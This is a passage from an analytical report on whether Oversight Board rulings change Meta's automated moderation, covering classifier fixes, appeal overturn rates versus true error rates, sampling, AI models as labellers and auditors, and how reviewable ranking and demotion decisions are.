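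Fourteen more posts a day is a small gain for a word that had caused more removals than any other. But the count includes only posts with more than 50,000 views, and most people never write a post that reaches that many. The change may have helped them far more or far less than the count indicates.

The two periods also differed in ways unrelated to Meta's rule. Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October 2024, at the start of the second period, and his death is the kind of event that leads people to write "martyr". Posts also depend on the ranking software to reach 50,000 views, so a change in ranking could have raised the count without any change in removals.

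Both the slogan and the "shaheed" studies count only posts that are on the platform, because research tools don't show outsiders the posts Meta removed. The studies therefore can't calculate how many removals were wrong. The count rises when Meta stops wrongly removing news reports and condolences, but it also rises when Meta wrongly leaves up posts that praise a terrorist attack. To measure the error rate, someone would have to sample removed and surviving posts from before and after the change and judge each one against the rule.

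### A better classifier for breast cancer images

In October 2020 a Brazilian Instagram user posted eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of them showing nipples, with a Portuguese title explaining that they were meant to raise awareness. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* found that Facebook's rules expressly permitted such pictures, but the nudity classifier, which couldn't read the title, had removed the post. Facebook restored it in December, after the awareness campaign had ended.

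The Board recommended improving the software because changing the rule would have achieved nothing. Meta accepted that it could do more to stop its models from removing nudity that it allows. By July 2021 it had improved Instagram's ability to recognize from text when a post is about breast cancer, and it reported developing a new classifier for health content.

Meta has published two figures for the effect, both for early 2023. According to the better-known one, the improvements sent human reviewers an additional 1,000 posts between 21 March and 18 April that the software would previously have removed. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) gives 2,500 for the period from 25 February to 27 March. The periods overlap by a week and are almost the same length, but the first figure is less than half the second, so one-month counts evidently vary a great deal. Neither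 period includes October, when people post most of this material.

This comparison is better than the Board's before-and-after counts in one respect. Meta estimated what the old software would have done with the same posts, so a busy news month or a popular campaign can't by itself create a difference between the two versions. But the count doesn't include what reviewers then decided. If they removed half of the 1,000 posts, the improvement saved only 500. Outsiders also have to trust Meta's estimate.

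The two figures work out at about 36 and 83 posts a day. Even the higher one equals only about one in 7,000 of the wrong removals Meta estimated it made each day in the third quarter of 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods are more than two years apart. But even at 36 a day, one decision sends about 13,000 posts a year to a reviewer, or 200 times as many as the Board decided in 2024.

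But the errors continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) again overturned a removal and repeated the Board's earlier advice. The Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) reports that Meta wrongly removed at least 15 more breast cancer posts by users in 11 countries in October and November 2024, more than three years after the improvement. Six had drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars with nipple tattoos, and four were photographs accompanying people's accounts of the disease. Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them.

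Nobody can estimate the error rate from these fifteen posts, because the Board picked them from the appeals it received and Meta may have handled thousands of similar posts correctly that month. The posts do show that some plain mistakes remained after the improvement. In at least nine of them, the captions or hashtags explained the picture, and software trained to read words printed on an image will miss that explanation unless it also considers the surrounding text.

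The Board had made two other recommendations in 2021 that might have caught such mistakes. The first was that Meta regularly audit a representative sample of its automated removals, which the Board considers Meta never addressed. The second was that Meta guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals. Meta declined because reviewers already handled most of these appeals, except when it was short of staff. If reviewers did look at some of the 15 appeals, human review also failed, and the second recommendation would have helped less than the Board hoped.

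### A shorter queue for prominent accounts

When the Board examined cross-check, Meta's extra review for influential accounts, it found that a prominent user's rule-breaking post could stay up for weeks or months while awaiting review, including the early days when most people would see it. The Board made 32 recommendations about who should be eligible, how fast reviews should be and what Meta should disclose.

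The published result is about speed. Meta told the Board that for 90 per cent of the tasks created in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96 per cent lower than in the second half of 2022. That would cut a 25-day wait to one day. Ordinary variation can hardly explain a drop that large. The drop also seems plausible, since a company can clear a backlog by assigning more people to it or sending fewer posts to it.

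Much depends on which tasks make up the missing 10 per cent. If Meta left out the slowest ones, it left out the ones most like the cases that had alarmed the Board. In a queue of 100 posts, the average wait would fall by 76 per cent if 90 posts went from 25 days to one day while the ten slowest still took 60.

Meta also gave no figure for the share of cross-check decisions that were right, so the shorter wait doesn't show that decisions became more accurate. The Board deserves some of the credit for the shorter queue, but a whistleblower had already exposed the programme and embarrassed the company, so Meta had other reasons to act. The Board's advice also didn't settle who belongs in cross-check, as the Board's October 2026 complaint about the No Kings accounts showed.

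### Reclaimed slurs and image carousels

Meta's hate speech policy makes an exception for slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer history and culture in the Arab world published a post with several images that discussed Arabic slurs. Meta removed it, and the Oversight Board (2022) overturned the decision because the exception plainly applied.

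A similar mistake led to a case from Argentina. A user had written a political poem across several images in a carousel, one of which contained slurs. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* reports that moderators assessed only that image. The Board thought it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to recognise the permitted use of the slurs without seeing the rest. It recommended that reviewers see the whole carousel before deciding. It also asked for a process to ensure that Meta's review tools can handle each new type of post. Meta said it already did the latter but published no evidence.

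In September 2025 a Brazilian user posted a carousel of nine images honouring the relationships of older lesbians. Two contained "sapatão", a slur that many Brazilian lesbians have reclaimed. Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur. In *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, published in April 2026, the Oversight Board wrote of Meta's "repeated errors" with both reclaimed slurs and carousels.

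Two months later, the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) described five more wrongful removals. The removed posts included a Greek drag performer's description of herself, an affectionate use of "cholo" between friends in Ecuador, and a Hindi video about a nineteenth-century Dalit revolutionary whose surname Meta treated as a casteist insult. Only one of the five posts was in English.

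Like the breast cancer cases, these cases don't show whether the error rate rose or fell between 2022 and 2026. Meta may have become much better at recognising reclaimed slurs and still made enough mistakes to lead to a few Board decisions. But anyone who claims that the 2022 ruling changed other moderation decisions needs evidence, and Meta hasn't published any. In 2024 the Board asked Meta for the results of its internal accuracy audits in a form that allowed comparison between languages. By June 2026 Meta had launched the first version of a new system for measuring precision and promised to share data as the system matured.

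### Why a corrected rule may not change a classifier

Meta can correct a bank entry in one step, by deleting it or marking it as harmless. The next copy of the image then stays up, with no retraining needed. But the correction covers only that image and close copies. Removing from the bank the cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone would not have protected another artist's different cartoon on the same subject.

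A written rule covers much more, but its effect depends on who or what applies it. Reviewers can follow new guidance the same week, but only for the posts that reach them. If a classifier's confidence score is high enough to trigger automatic removal, no reviewer sees the post and the guidance doesn't affect the decision.

A typical classifier learns from past examples which features tend to go with a violation, so changing the written rule doesn't affect its decisions until engineers change the classifier too. Suppose Meta has 40,000 old posts that reviewers labelled as violations because they contained "shaheed". After the rule changes, many of those labels are wrong. If engineers train the next version on these posts, it will reproduce the old rule unless someone first relabels them or removes them from the training data.

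Even correct labels may not be enough to train a classifier to recognise a rare exception. If, for example, 100 of 100,000 training images are permitted breast cancer pictures, a classifier that gets all 100 wrong and everything else right is still 99.9 per cent accurate. Engineers who look only at overall accuracy would miss the problem. They have to test the exception separately, and for slurs they have to test it in every language, because handling an English word better may not help with a Greek or Hindi one.

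The software also needs access to the information that makes the exception apply. The explanation for the first breast cancer post was in Portuguese text on the picture, which the software couldn't read. For the Argentine poem, the explanation was in the other images, which even the human reviewer couldn't see. Rewriting the policy wouldn't have helped in either case.

Engineers can also raise the classifier's threshold or send uncertain posts to reviewers instead of removing them. Meta promised this kind of manual review for breast cancer images, along with more training data and better image recognition. But a higher threshold leaves up more pornography, and extra referrals take up reviewers' time.

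Newer AI systems could narrow the gap between a written rule and what the software enforces. Staff can include the policy in a large language model's instructions, so editing the policy changes those instructions. Meta would still have to test whether the model follows the new wording, because a model given an exception for reclaimed slurs can still misjudge who is speaking. Meta announced in 2026 that it was gradually moving to more advanced AI, but the June 2026 slur decision can't show whether the move has helped because its five posts date from 2025.

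### Which rulings spread

The leverage argument is strongest where Meta can carry out a ruling with one change that its software applies to everyone. Deleting a bank entry is such a change, but it affects only one image. A new product feature can affect far more people. In 2025, following a recommendation in the Board's first policy advisory opinion, Meta began letting users avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing an educational exercise. The Board reports that nearly 3 million people started the exercise within about three months, and that more than 80 per cent of those on Facebook finished it.

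That is a much larger effect than the other cases can demonstrate, and it doesn't depend on how well a classifier interprets posts. But it doesn't change the accuracy of removals. Someone whose harmless post Meta has removed can complete the exercise instead of appealing and keep a clean record, but the post stays down.

Rulings on a particular word or phrase probably affect other posts too. Reviewers and software can both find "shaheed" in a post, and lifting a ban on a word is simpler than teaching software when to make an exception. The Board's counts are consistent with this, but wars, protests and ranking changes affect them too much to establish how large the effect was. The Facebook result for the Iranian slogan is also a reason for caution.

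Rulings that tell Meta to apply an exception it already has are the least reliable at changing other automated decisions. Whether a nipple is shown for medical reasons or a slur is used affectionately depends on captions, neighbouring images, and who is speaking to whom. The Board can order Meta to restore the post and explain why the removal was wrong, but there is no single entry or sentence for Meta to correct. Someone has to keep testing the software on that exception in each language, which is similar to the audit of automated removals that the Board asked for in 2021.

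## What appealed cases show about errors across a platform

Outside reviewers and platforms publish very different figures for how often platforms make mistakes. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), reviewers disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 decisions where they saw the disputed content. They rejected 52 per cent of the removals and 63 per cent of the decisions to leave content up. Most of the Appeals Centre's disputes concern Meta's services, yet Meta says that only 8 or 9 per cent of its removals are wrong, and that these make up less than 0.1 per cent of all content.

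The 63 per cent doesn't contradict Meta's figures, because neither of them counts rule-breaking posts left up. The 52 per cent does concern removals, and it is about six times Meta's estimate. Both can still be right, because an *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer finds wrong, covers only decisions that somebody contested.

### From an error rate to an overturn rate

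Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 10 per cent of the removals are wrong. Appeals come from 5 per cent of the users whose posts broke no rule and 0.5 per cent of the others, most of whom know they broke a rule.

| Removals | Number | Share appealed | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Correct | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.95% | 9,500 |

A reviewer who judges every appeal correctly will overturn 5,000 of 9,500 decisions, or 53 per cent, even though the platform's true error rate is 10 per cent.

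The result depends on how much more likely people with a good case are to appeal. In the example they are ten times as likely, which turns odds of error of 1 to 9 among all removals into odds of 10 to 9 among appeals. An overturn rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how many removals were wrong. The Appeals Centre's 52 per cent would mean that 52 per cent of all removals were wrong if people with a good case were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, but 35 per cent if they were twice as likely, about 10 per cent if they were ten times as likely, and about 2 per cent if they were fifty times as likely. To learn the real ratio, someone would have to check removals that nobody appealed.

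Platforms add a second filter when they fail to hand over the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe decided nearly 1,800 disputes about removals but saw the content in fewer than 600. If platforms are quicker to supply posts they are confident they removed correctly, the 52 per cent overturn rate is too low for all the disputes it received. If they can't find some of the posts, the gap may matter little. The filter excludes so many disputes about suspended accounts that their overturn rate, 35 per cent, is nearly useless as a guide to bans in general. That rate comes from fewer than 150 decisions, although users had submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

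### Where appeals point

Appeals are a poor measure of overall accuracy, but they can show where to look for errors. They are most useful when many concern the same image, as with the Colombian police cartoon, or the same rule or language.

Appeals Centre Europe's counts differ greatly between policies:

| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 | 0 of 19 |
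| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 | 11 of 18 |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 | 36 of 45 |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 | 1,006 of 1,433 |

For restricted goods, reviewers often found that platforms had removed too much and never that they had left too much up, so an auditor could reasonably start by checking whether the removal threshold for that policy is too low. The hate speech figures suggest the opposite problem, but hate speech makes up about two-thirds of the reviewed disputes over content left up, largely because campaign groups look for it. The overall figure of 63 per cent therefore depends heavily on what those groups chose to submit.

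Comparisons between languages have the same weakness. Reviewers sided with digiQ, the Slovak organisation, in 84 per cent of its disputes and with Poland's "NEVER AGAIN" Association in 64 per cent. Platforms may moderate Slovak worse than Polish, or digiQ may choose its cases more carefully. The difference between platforms is just as hard to interpret. Reviewers rejected 83 per cent of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 58 per cent of YouTube's, but the posts differed, and so did the people who reported them.

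Appeals can also disprove a platform's claim about its accuracy, even though they can't measure that accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* bases this argument on the number of reversals. Each justified reversal corrects a wrong removal, so dividing these reversals by all removals gives a minimum error rate. In the invented example, that minimum is 5,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.5 per cent, so a claim that 99.8 per cent of removals were correct would be false. When few people appeal, or the platform counts too early, the minimum is lower and the test catches fewer false claims, but it still doesn't reject true ones.

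The test fails if reviewers reverse correct decisions, whether by mistake or to placate a customer. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) recommends that platforms have someone judge a sample of successful appeals again without knowing the outcome. The removals and the appeals must also belong to the same population. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and restored 8.95 million, which would put the error rate at 4.4 per cent or more if every restoration was justified. TikTok has also claimed that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions, leaving 2.4 per cent wrong. If both figures described the same removals, the claim would be false. But they may cover different places, periods and kinds of decision, so the comparison gives outsiders a reason to question the claim but doesn't disprove it.

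### Measuring errors with a random sample

A random sample removes the bias because chance, and not a user's anger or persistence, determines which removals a reviewer sees. The number of cases needed is surprisingly small:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here *n* is the number of removals to check, *p* is the expected error rate and *e* is the margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, so about 95 out of 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin of the true rate. For an error rate near 10 per cent and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0001, or about 3,460 cases.

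The formula for the sample size does not include the platform's total number of removals. A correction for small totals reduces the sample to about 3,450 if the platform made a million removals, and has almost no effect if it made 490 million. One person checking 150 removals a day could finish the sample in 23 working days. The Appeals Centre's reviewers examined 2,907 decisions in a year, which would have been nearly enough to estimate a large platform's error rate if the decisions had been a random sample of its removals.

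But an overall rate can hide bad results for a particular language or rule. Measuring each combination of 30 languages and 20 policies means 600 groups, which would take about 2.1 million reviews at 3,460 cases each. At the same speed, one person would need about 63 years to do them, not counting second opinions. Accepting a margin of error of five percentage points reduces the sample to about 138 cases per group, or 83,000 in total, which one person could review in two and a half years. The smaller sample is too imprecise to distinguish an error rate of 9 per cent from one of 11, but it would reveal a group where 40 per cent of removals were wrong.

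Some groups will also have too few removals for Meta to calculate precision, so it uses the figure for the next larger group. Suppose it has only 40 samples of bullying removals in Slovak and instead applies the precision for bullying in every language. If its Slovak removals are much less accurate than average, the published total won't show it. This method hides errors where moderation is most likely to be weak, because a language with few samples probably also provides few examples for training a classifier.

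Sampling also corrects very few mistakes. In a sample of 3,460 removals with a 10 per cent error rate, reviewers would find about 346 mistakes and could restore those posts, but Meta estimated that it made 52.7 million wrong removals in one quarter. Users whose posts were wrongly removed but not sampled would still need an appeal, or a change to whatever caused the mistake.

### Sampling for rare violations

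Precision is fairly easy to estimate from a sample of removals because wrong removals are common among them. Prevalence is harder to estimate. If hate speech makes up 0.05 per cent of views, a random sample of 3,460 views would include only about two views of hate speech. A platform would need to sample about 192,000 views to estimate prevalence to within 0.01 percentage points.

Meta reduces this number by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. If people saw a type of violation more often in groups than in the main feed, Meta would draw more views from groups. Its staff then label the samples by hand, checking the whole post even if the viewer saw only part of it. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. The samples exclude private messages and come from parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 per cent of views.

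Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has automated much of this work. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day for more than a year. It is more likely to sample posts that many people saw and that Pinterest's safety models score as risky, then weights the results to correct for this. A post that is ten times as likely as another to be sampled gets one-tenth of the weight. For the same number of labels, the company found 6 to 11 times as many violations as it did by sampling on views alone.

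The correction also keeps errors in the platform's own classifiers from biasing the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in a simulation, the margin of error grew by 63 per cent, but the average estimate hardly changed. An outside auditor who knew each post's chance of selection could therefore use a platform's scores to find rare violations without having to trust that the scores were accurate.

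Changes in labelling also affect the figures, and better sampling can't fix that. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an increase in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and an increase in graphic violence on Facebook to changes meant to reduce wrongful removals. Readers had to rely on Meta to tell the two causes apart.

According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group found the company's measurements sound and asked for additional ones. Facebook then began publishing how much content users appealed and how much it restored. The group's endorsement is of limited use now because Meta is changing who does the labelling.

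### Language models as labellers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta put the prevalence of nudity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent of views, down from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent at the end of 2025. It attributed the fall to large language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. If AI also labelled some of the samples, part of the fall could come from the change in labelling. Meta could check this by having both people and the AI label the same views from each period.

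Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling costs Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about one-fifteenth of the time. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) considers product experiments, in which a platform shows different versions of its ranking or filters to different users. Even AI labelling quickly becomes too expensive there if the platform runs a separate job for each version and each group of users.

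When violations are rare, a tiny rate of false alarms can also badly distort the estimate. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 views are of rule-breaking posts, an AI that catches 90 per cent of these will find 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the acceptable views, it adds 999 false alarms. The measured prevalence is then 0.19 per cent, almost double the true 0.1 per cent.

A platform can correct for this if it knows how often the AI makes each kind of mistake. The formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, subtracts the false alarm rate from the measured prevalence and divides the result by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. In the example, that is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which recovers the true prevalence of about 0.1%. To measure the AI's mistakes, Pinterest has people review a random part of each day's sample, and it applies the correction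 when false alarms reach roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Pinterest has also compared AI models with its human reviewers, using posts that its policy specialists had already judged. The figures below, from Dobi and colleagues, cover one policy area. Each is the difference in percentage points from a single trained, non-specialist reviewer.

| Labeller | Violations caught | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged |
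|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Three AI calls, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 |

No model beat the human reviewer on both measures, though newer models may. Gemini caught a higher share of violations than Claude, by 18 percentage points. If the human reviewer caught 80 per cent, Gemini would find 840 of 1,000 violations and Claude 660. A platform that switched from Gemini to Claude could therefore report a large fall in prevalence even though nothing had changed for its users.

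A model's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, tested GPT-5 on adult content with two sets of instructions. With instructions designed to avoid false alarms, it caught 10 points fewer violations than the human reviewer. With more balanced instructions, it caught 13.5 points more but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more acceptable posts. Whoever writes the instructions in effect sets a threshold, so an outside auditor would need to see them.

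AI models look closer to human moderators in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), which compares several models with the moderation service of the social network Bluesky. The models matched the service's labels on 84 to 98 per cent of posts. When judging whether a post was rude, they agreed with the service 84 to 91 per cent of the time, while human moderators agreed with each other 83 to 92 per cent of the time.

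That variation between people also makes errors harder to measure. If two careful people disagree about roughly one post in ten, an estimated error rate of 10 per cent may depend heavily on who labelled the posts. Rudeness is unusually subjective and spam is much easier to agree on, so the problem is probably smaller for most of Meta's removals. It is likely to be worst for the political and cultural disputes that reach outside reviewers.

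Average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on appeals, which include a disproportionate share of difficult cases. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements between Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed posts like ordinary ones can conceal a model's weaknesses. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often disagree markedly about whether the same content is hate speech. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes one possible division of labour, in which AI decides easy cases quickly and gives human experts reasons and the relevant rules in hard ones. This could save reviewers time, but tired reviewers may simply accept the AI's reasons.

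### When the reviewer repeats the system's mistakes

A second review is useful only if it can catch errors the first one missed. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 removals, of which 100 are wrong, and 60 of those 100 are affectionate uses of slurs that the platform's AI misclassified. If the auditor uses an AI that makes the same mistake, it will approve those 60 removals and find only the other 40 errors. The auditor will report an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 10. Increasing the sample to 100,000 would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

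Human reviewers can also misread a policy in the same way. Tian and colleagues warn that this has probably happened when reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists. Pinterest looks for this by testing people and models against the specialists' answers. But the specialists work for Pinterest, so the test can't reveal a mistake in how the company interprets its rules.

Using an AI from another company may help less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike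 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

Neither result came from content moderation, and the 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to it directly. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so for removal decisions the important figure is how often they are wrong about the same posts. Another test by Kim and colleagues is closer to moderation. Models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted a vacancy, and again they tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

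Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The grader consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It especially overrated models from its own company, and it underrated models more accurate than itself. If moderation works the same way, an AI auditor will overrate a platform's older classifiers and may mark a new system's correct decisions as errors.

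Pinterest keeps the AI that measures prevalence separate from the models that enforce its rules. Meta did not say in its March announcement whether it does the same. An outside auditor could test whether the measuring AI makes the same mistakes as the enforcement models by giving it posts that a dispute settlement body has already judged, without revealing the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe has more than 1,700 decisions in which its reviewers saw the content and disagreed with the platform. These cases are too unrepresentative to give an error rate, but they are a demanding test of whether the AI can recognise mistakes that the platform missed.

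## Whether review reaches ranking and recommendation

Reviewers can't learn anything from a sample of removals about a post that stayed up but hardly anyone saw. Distribution decisions determine how many people see such a post, and platforms make thousands of them for every removal. Hiring more reviewers would not extend case review to these decisions, because usually nobody has made a judgment about the post that a reviewer could find mistaken.

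### How a feed puts posts in order

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The software estimated how likely each viewer was to like, repost, reply to or report each candidate post. It multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. The table applies two of these weights to invented probabilities for one viewer.

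| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a community garden | 10% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185 |
| Jibe at a politician | 4% | 3% | 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425 |

The jibe ranks higher, although this viewer is less than half as likely to like it. Her neighbour, who never argues online, might see the two posts in the opposite order. The gardener has nothing to appeal, since the software applied no rule to the photo and its position depended on what else could appear on the same screen. She can't see either feed, so she wouldn't know that the photo had ranked below the jibe in one of them.

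If Twitter had given replies a weight of 1, the photo would score 0.06 and the jibe 0.05, and the order would reverse. Setting the reply weight at 13.5 therefore affects every feed without being a decision about any particular post.

### When a low position is a penalty

Demotion is easier to review because a reviewer can compare the post's score with what it would have been without the penalty. Suppose a classifier labels the jibe as close to harassment and the platform multiplies the post's score by 0.2. The score falls to 0.085, below the garden photo's. The reviewer can also check whether the classifier was right.

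Article 17 of the DSA treats this kind of demotion as a restriction, like a removal. The platform must tell the author what it did, for how long and in which territory, what facts and rule or law it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision. The law's preamble lists demotion in recommender systems and "shadow banning" as examples.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, took X to court after it made his account harder to find in searches without telling him. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X should have given him reasons. He had to notice the restriction himself before he could complain about it.

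The line between penalty and ordinary ranking is not always clear. If the software predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that the viewer will report the jibe, the weight of −369 lowers its score by 0.369, to 0.056. That is a bigger drop than the penalty caused, but nobody has judged that the jibe comes close to breaking a rule. Article 17 covers restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers content illegal or incompatible with its terms. A platform could argue that a prediction about viewers is not a judgement of either kind, and could avoid giving reasons by replacing penalties with predictions. Paddy Leerssen, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, examined this boundary in *An End to Shadow Banning?* (2023) and found the duty to give reasons valuable but demotion hard to define.

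Meta also allows some posts that it will not recommend. It could argue that these posts comply with its terms, so it owes no explanation for not recommending them. That argument seems weak, because the DSA defines terms and conditions broadly enough to include rules about which posts qualify for recommendation.

### What the Oversight Board can review

Outside the EU, an author has only the recourse Meta allows. The Oversight Board's charter lets only Meta submit questions that go beyond whether a post should stay up, so an author who thinks Meta is hiding her posts can't bring that complaint to the board herself.

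The charter also limits what the Board can order. The Board can tell Meta to allow or remove a post, and it can reverse a "designation that led to an enforcement outcome", such as a finding that a video is graphic and needs a warning screen. It has only the powers the charter lists, which do not include setting a post's position in a feed or changing the weight of a reply.

Meta could widen this scope fairly easily. The charter lets the company make further remedies available to the Board. Under the Board's bylaws, users will eventually be able to appeal when a fact-checker rates their post "false", which can lead to demotion. But they could argue only that the post should not have been eligible for fact-checking, not that the rating was wrong. Meta can amend this part of the bylaws after consulting the Board, if the managers of the company that runs the Board consent.

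The Oversight Board has wanted to examine ranking since at least October 2022, when it announced the "curation of content" as one of its priorities. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) invites cases about the design of curation systems and gives the demotion of "borderline" posts as an example of less intrusive enforcement. Demotion is milder than removal for the post, but it can be worse for the author if a removal comes with a notice and an appeal and a demotion comes with neither.

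Even when the Board accepts a case, it may not learn how ranking affected the post. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook how the News Feed and other features had influenced the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer. Meta could still refuse such a request under the current bylaws.

### The harassment videos from India and Brazil

On 19 August 2026 the Board ruled on two videos that women had filmed on buses. In the first, which an Indian news organisation posted on Facebook, a man tries to reach under a woman's shirt and she confronts him. In the second, posted by a self-described journalist in Brazil, a man holds his genitals through his clothes. Both captions expressed concern about women's safety. Meta removed the videos under its policy on adult sexual exploitation and rejected both users' appeals.

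Meta restored the two videos after the Board chose the cases, but it limited them to adults and put them behind a "Mark as Sensitive" warning screen. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026), that screen automatically makes a post "non-recommendable", so Meta's software will not recommend the videos to other users, even though nobody had to decide that they were unsuitable for recommendation.

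The Board approved the age limit and the screen but not the bar on recommendations. It applied a test from human rights law, under which a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose. The age limit protected children, and the screen let adults choose whether to watch. The Board considered the bar unnecessary and said it kept the videos from people they were meant to reach, including legislators. Reaching legislators was a realistic aim, because hashtag campaigns had helped bring about Brazil's 2018 law against public sexual harassment.

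There is a case for Meta's caution. A recommended video reaches people who did not look for it, and some may not want even a blurred image of an assault in their feed. The Board's experts warned that shocking posts attract engagement and income, and that recommender systems can rarely distinguish concern from outrage. If Meta recommended every post that claimed to raise awareness, it would also reward people who use assault footage to gain followers. To address this, the Board asked Meta to explain to reviewers what counts as "sensational". Several reviewers and policy specialists had misjudged the Indian video under the existing exception, so the explanation would help only if reviewers could apply the new distinction more accurately.

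The effect of the bar is unknown because the ruling includes no view counts for the period after Meta restored the posts. Before removal, the Brazilian video had more than 150,000 views. The Indian one had just over 60, although the page had 1.1 million followers and the post stayed up from some time in November until December 2025. The ruling does not explain the low figure, which could have resulted from ranking or from some restriction while the post awaited review.

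Board member Nighat Dad wrote in *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried* that users can't appeal against non-recommendable status and may not even know about it. She also argued that more rounds of review would not have helped. People had assessed the Indian video four times and the Brazilian one twice, and an automatic rule still limited both posts after Meta corrected the decisions. She wants independent oversight of the ranking systems.

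The Board probably could not have ordered Meta to lift the bar on recommending the posts while keeping the warning screen. The bylaws provide for leaving a post up as it is, leaving it up with a warning screen, or removing it. The Board wrote that neither post should have been non-recommendable, but its general remedy was a recommendation that Meta separate the screen from the bar. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly, until 18 October 2026.

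If Meta agrees, one change could affect every awareness-raising post behind such a screen, without anyone having to judge the posts again. The link between the screen and the bar on recommendation is a single setting, closer to an entry in a matching bank than to an exception that a classifier has to learn.

### Earlier objections and Meta's replies

The Board had made the same objection to excluding posts from recommendations in December 2023, in its first two expedited rulings, which concerned the video from Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza and the kidnapped Israeli woman. According to the Board's announcement, Meta had restored both posts with warning screens but excluded them from recommendations, even though Meta accepted that they were meant to raise awareness.

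In *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta acknowledged the Board's disagreement and referred readers to its Help Center, which explains that some kinds of content are not eligible for recommendation. The company said it would give no further updates because the Board had made no recommendation to Meta. Meta has no duty to reply to an objection in the Board's reasoning, so it could leave the practice unchanged. The Board repeated its view in a case about a murdered Mexican mayoral candidate. In those cases, it did not ask Meta to stop excluding content from recommendation when it adds a warning screen, and the practice was still in place in 2026.

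In November 2025 the Oversight Board (2025) also raised concerns about the visibility of posts for Eating Disorders Awareness Week. In response to one of the Board's recommendations, Meta's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts Bundle* lists measures against wrongful enforcement during awareness campaigns. Meta considers that recommendation fully implemented, but says it may still limit such posts to adults and use warning screens. Fewer wrongful removals would help these campaigns, but a post that stays up can still lose its audience if the warning screen also bars it from being recommended.

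Two other recommendations went beyond single posts to the ranking system. After the Trump case, the Board asked Facebook to review how its design and policy choices might have contributed to the violence of 6 January 2021. Facebook agreed only in part. It pointed to its research partnership with outside academics and said that responsibility lay with the rioters and those who encouraged them. In April 2023, the Board urged Meta to commission an assessment of how features such as the News Feed's recommendation algorithms could amplify dangerous health misinformation, as Weatherbed reported for The Verge. The Board could request this system audit only because Meta had asked for advice on its COVID-19 rules.

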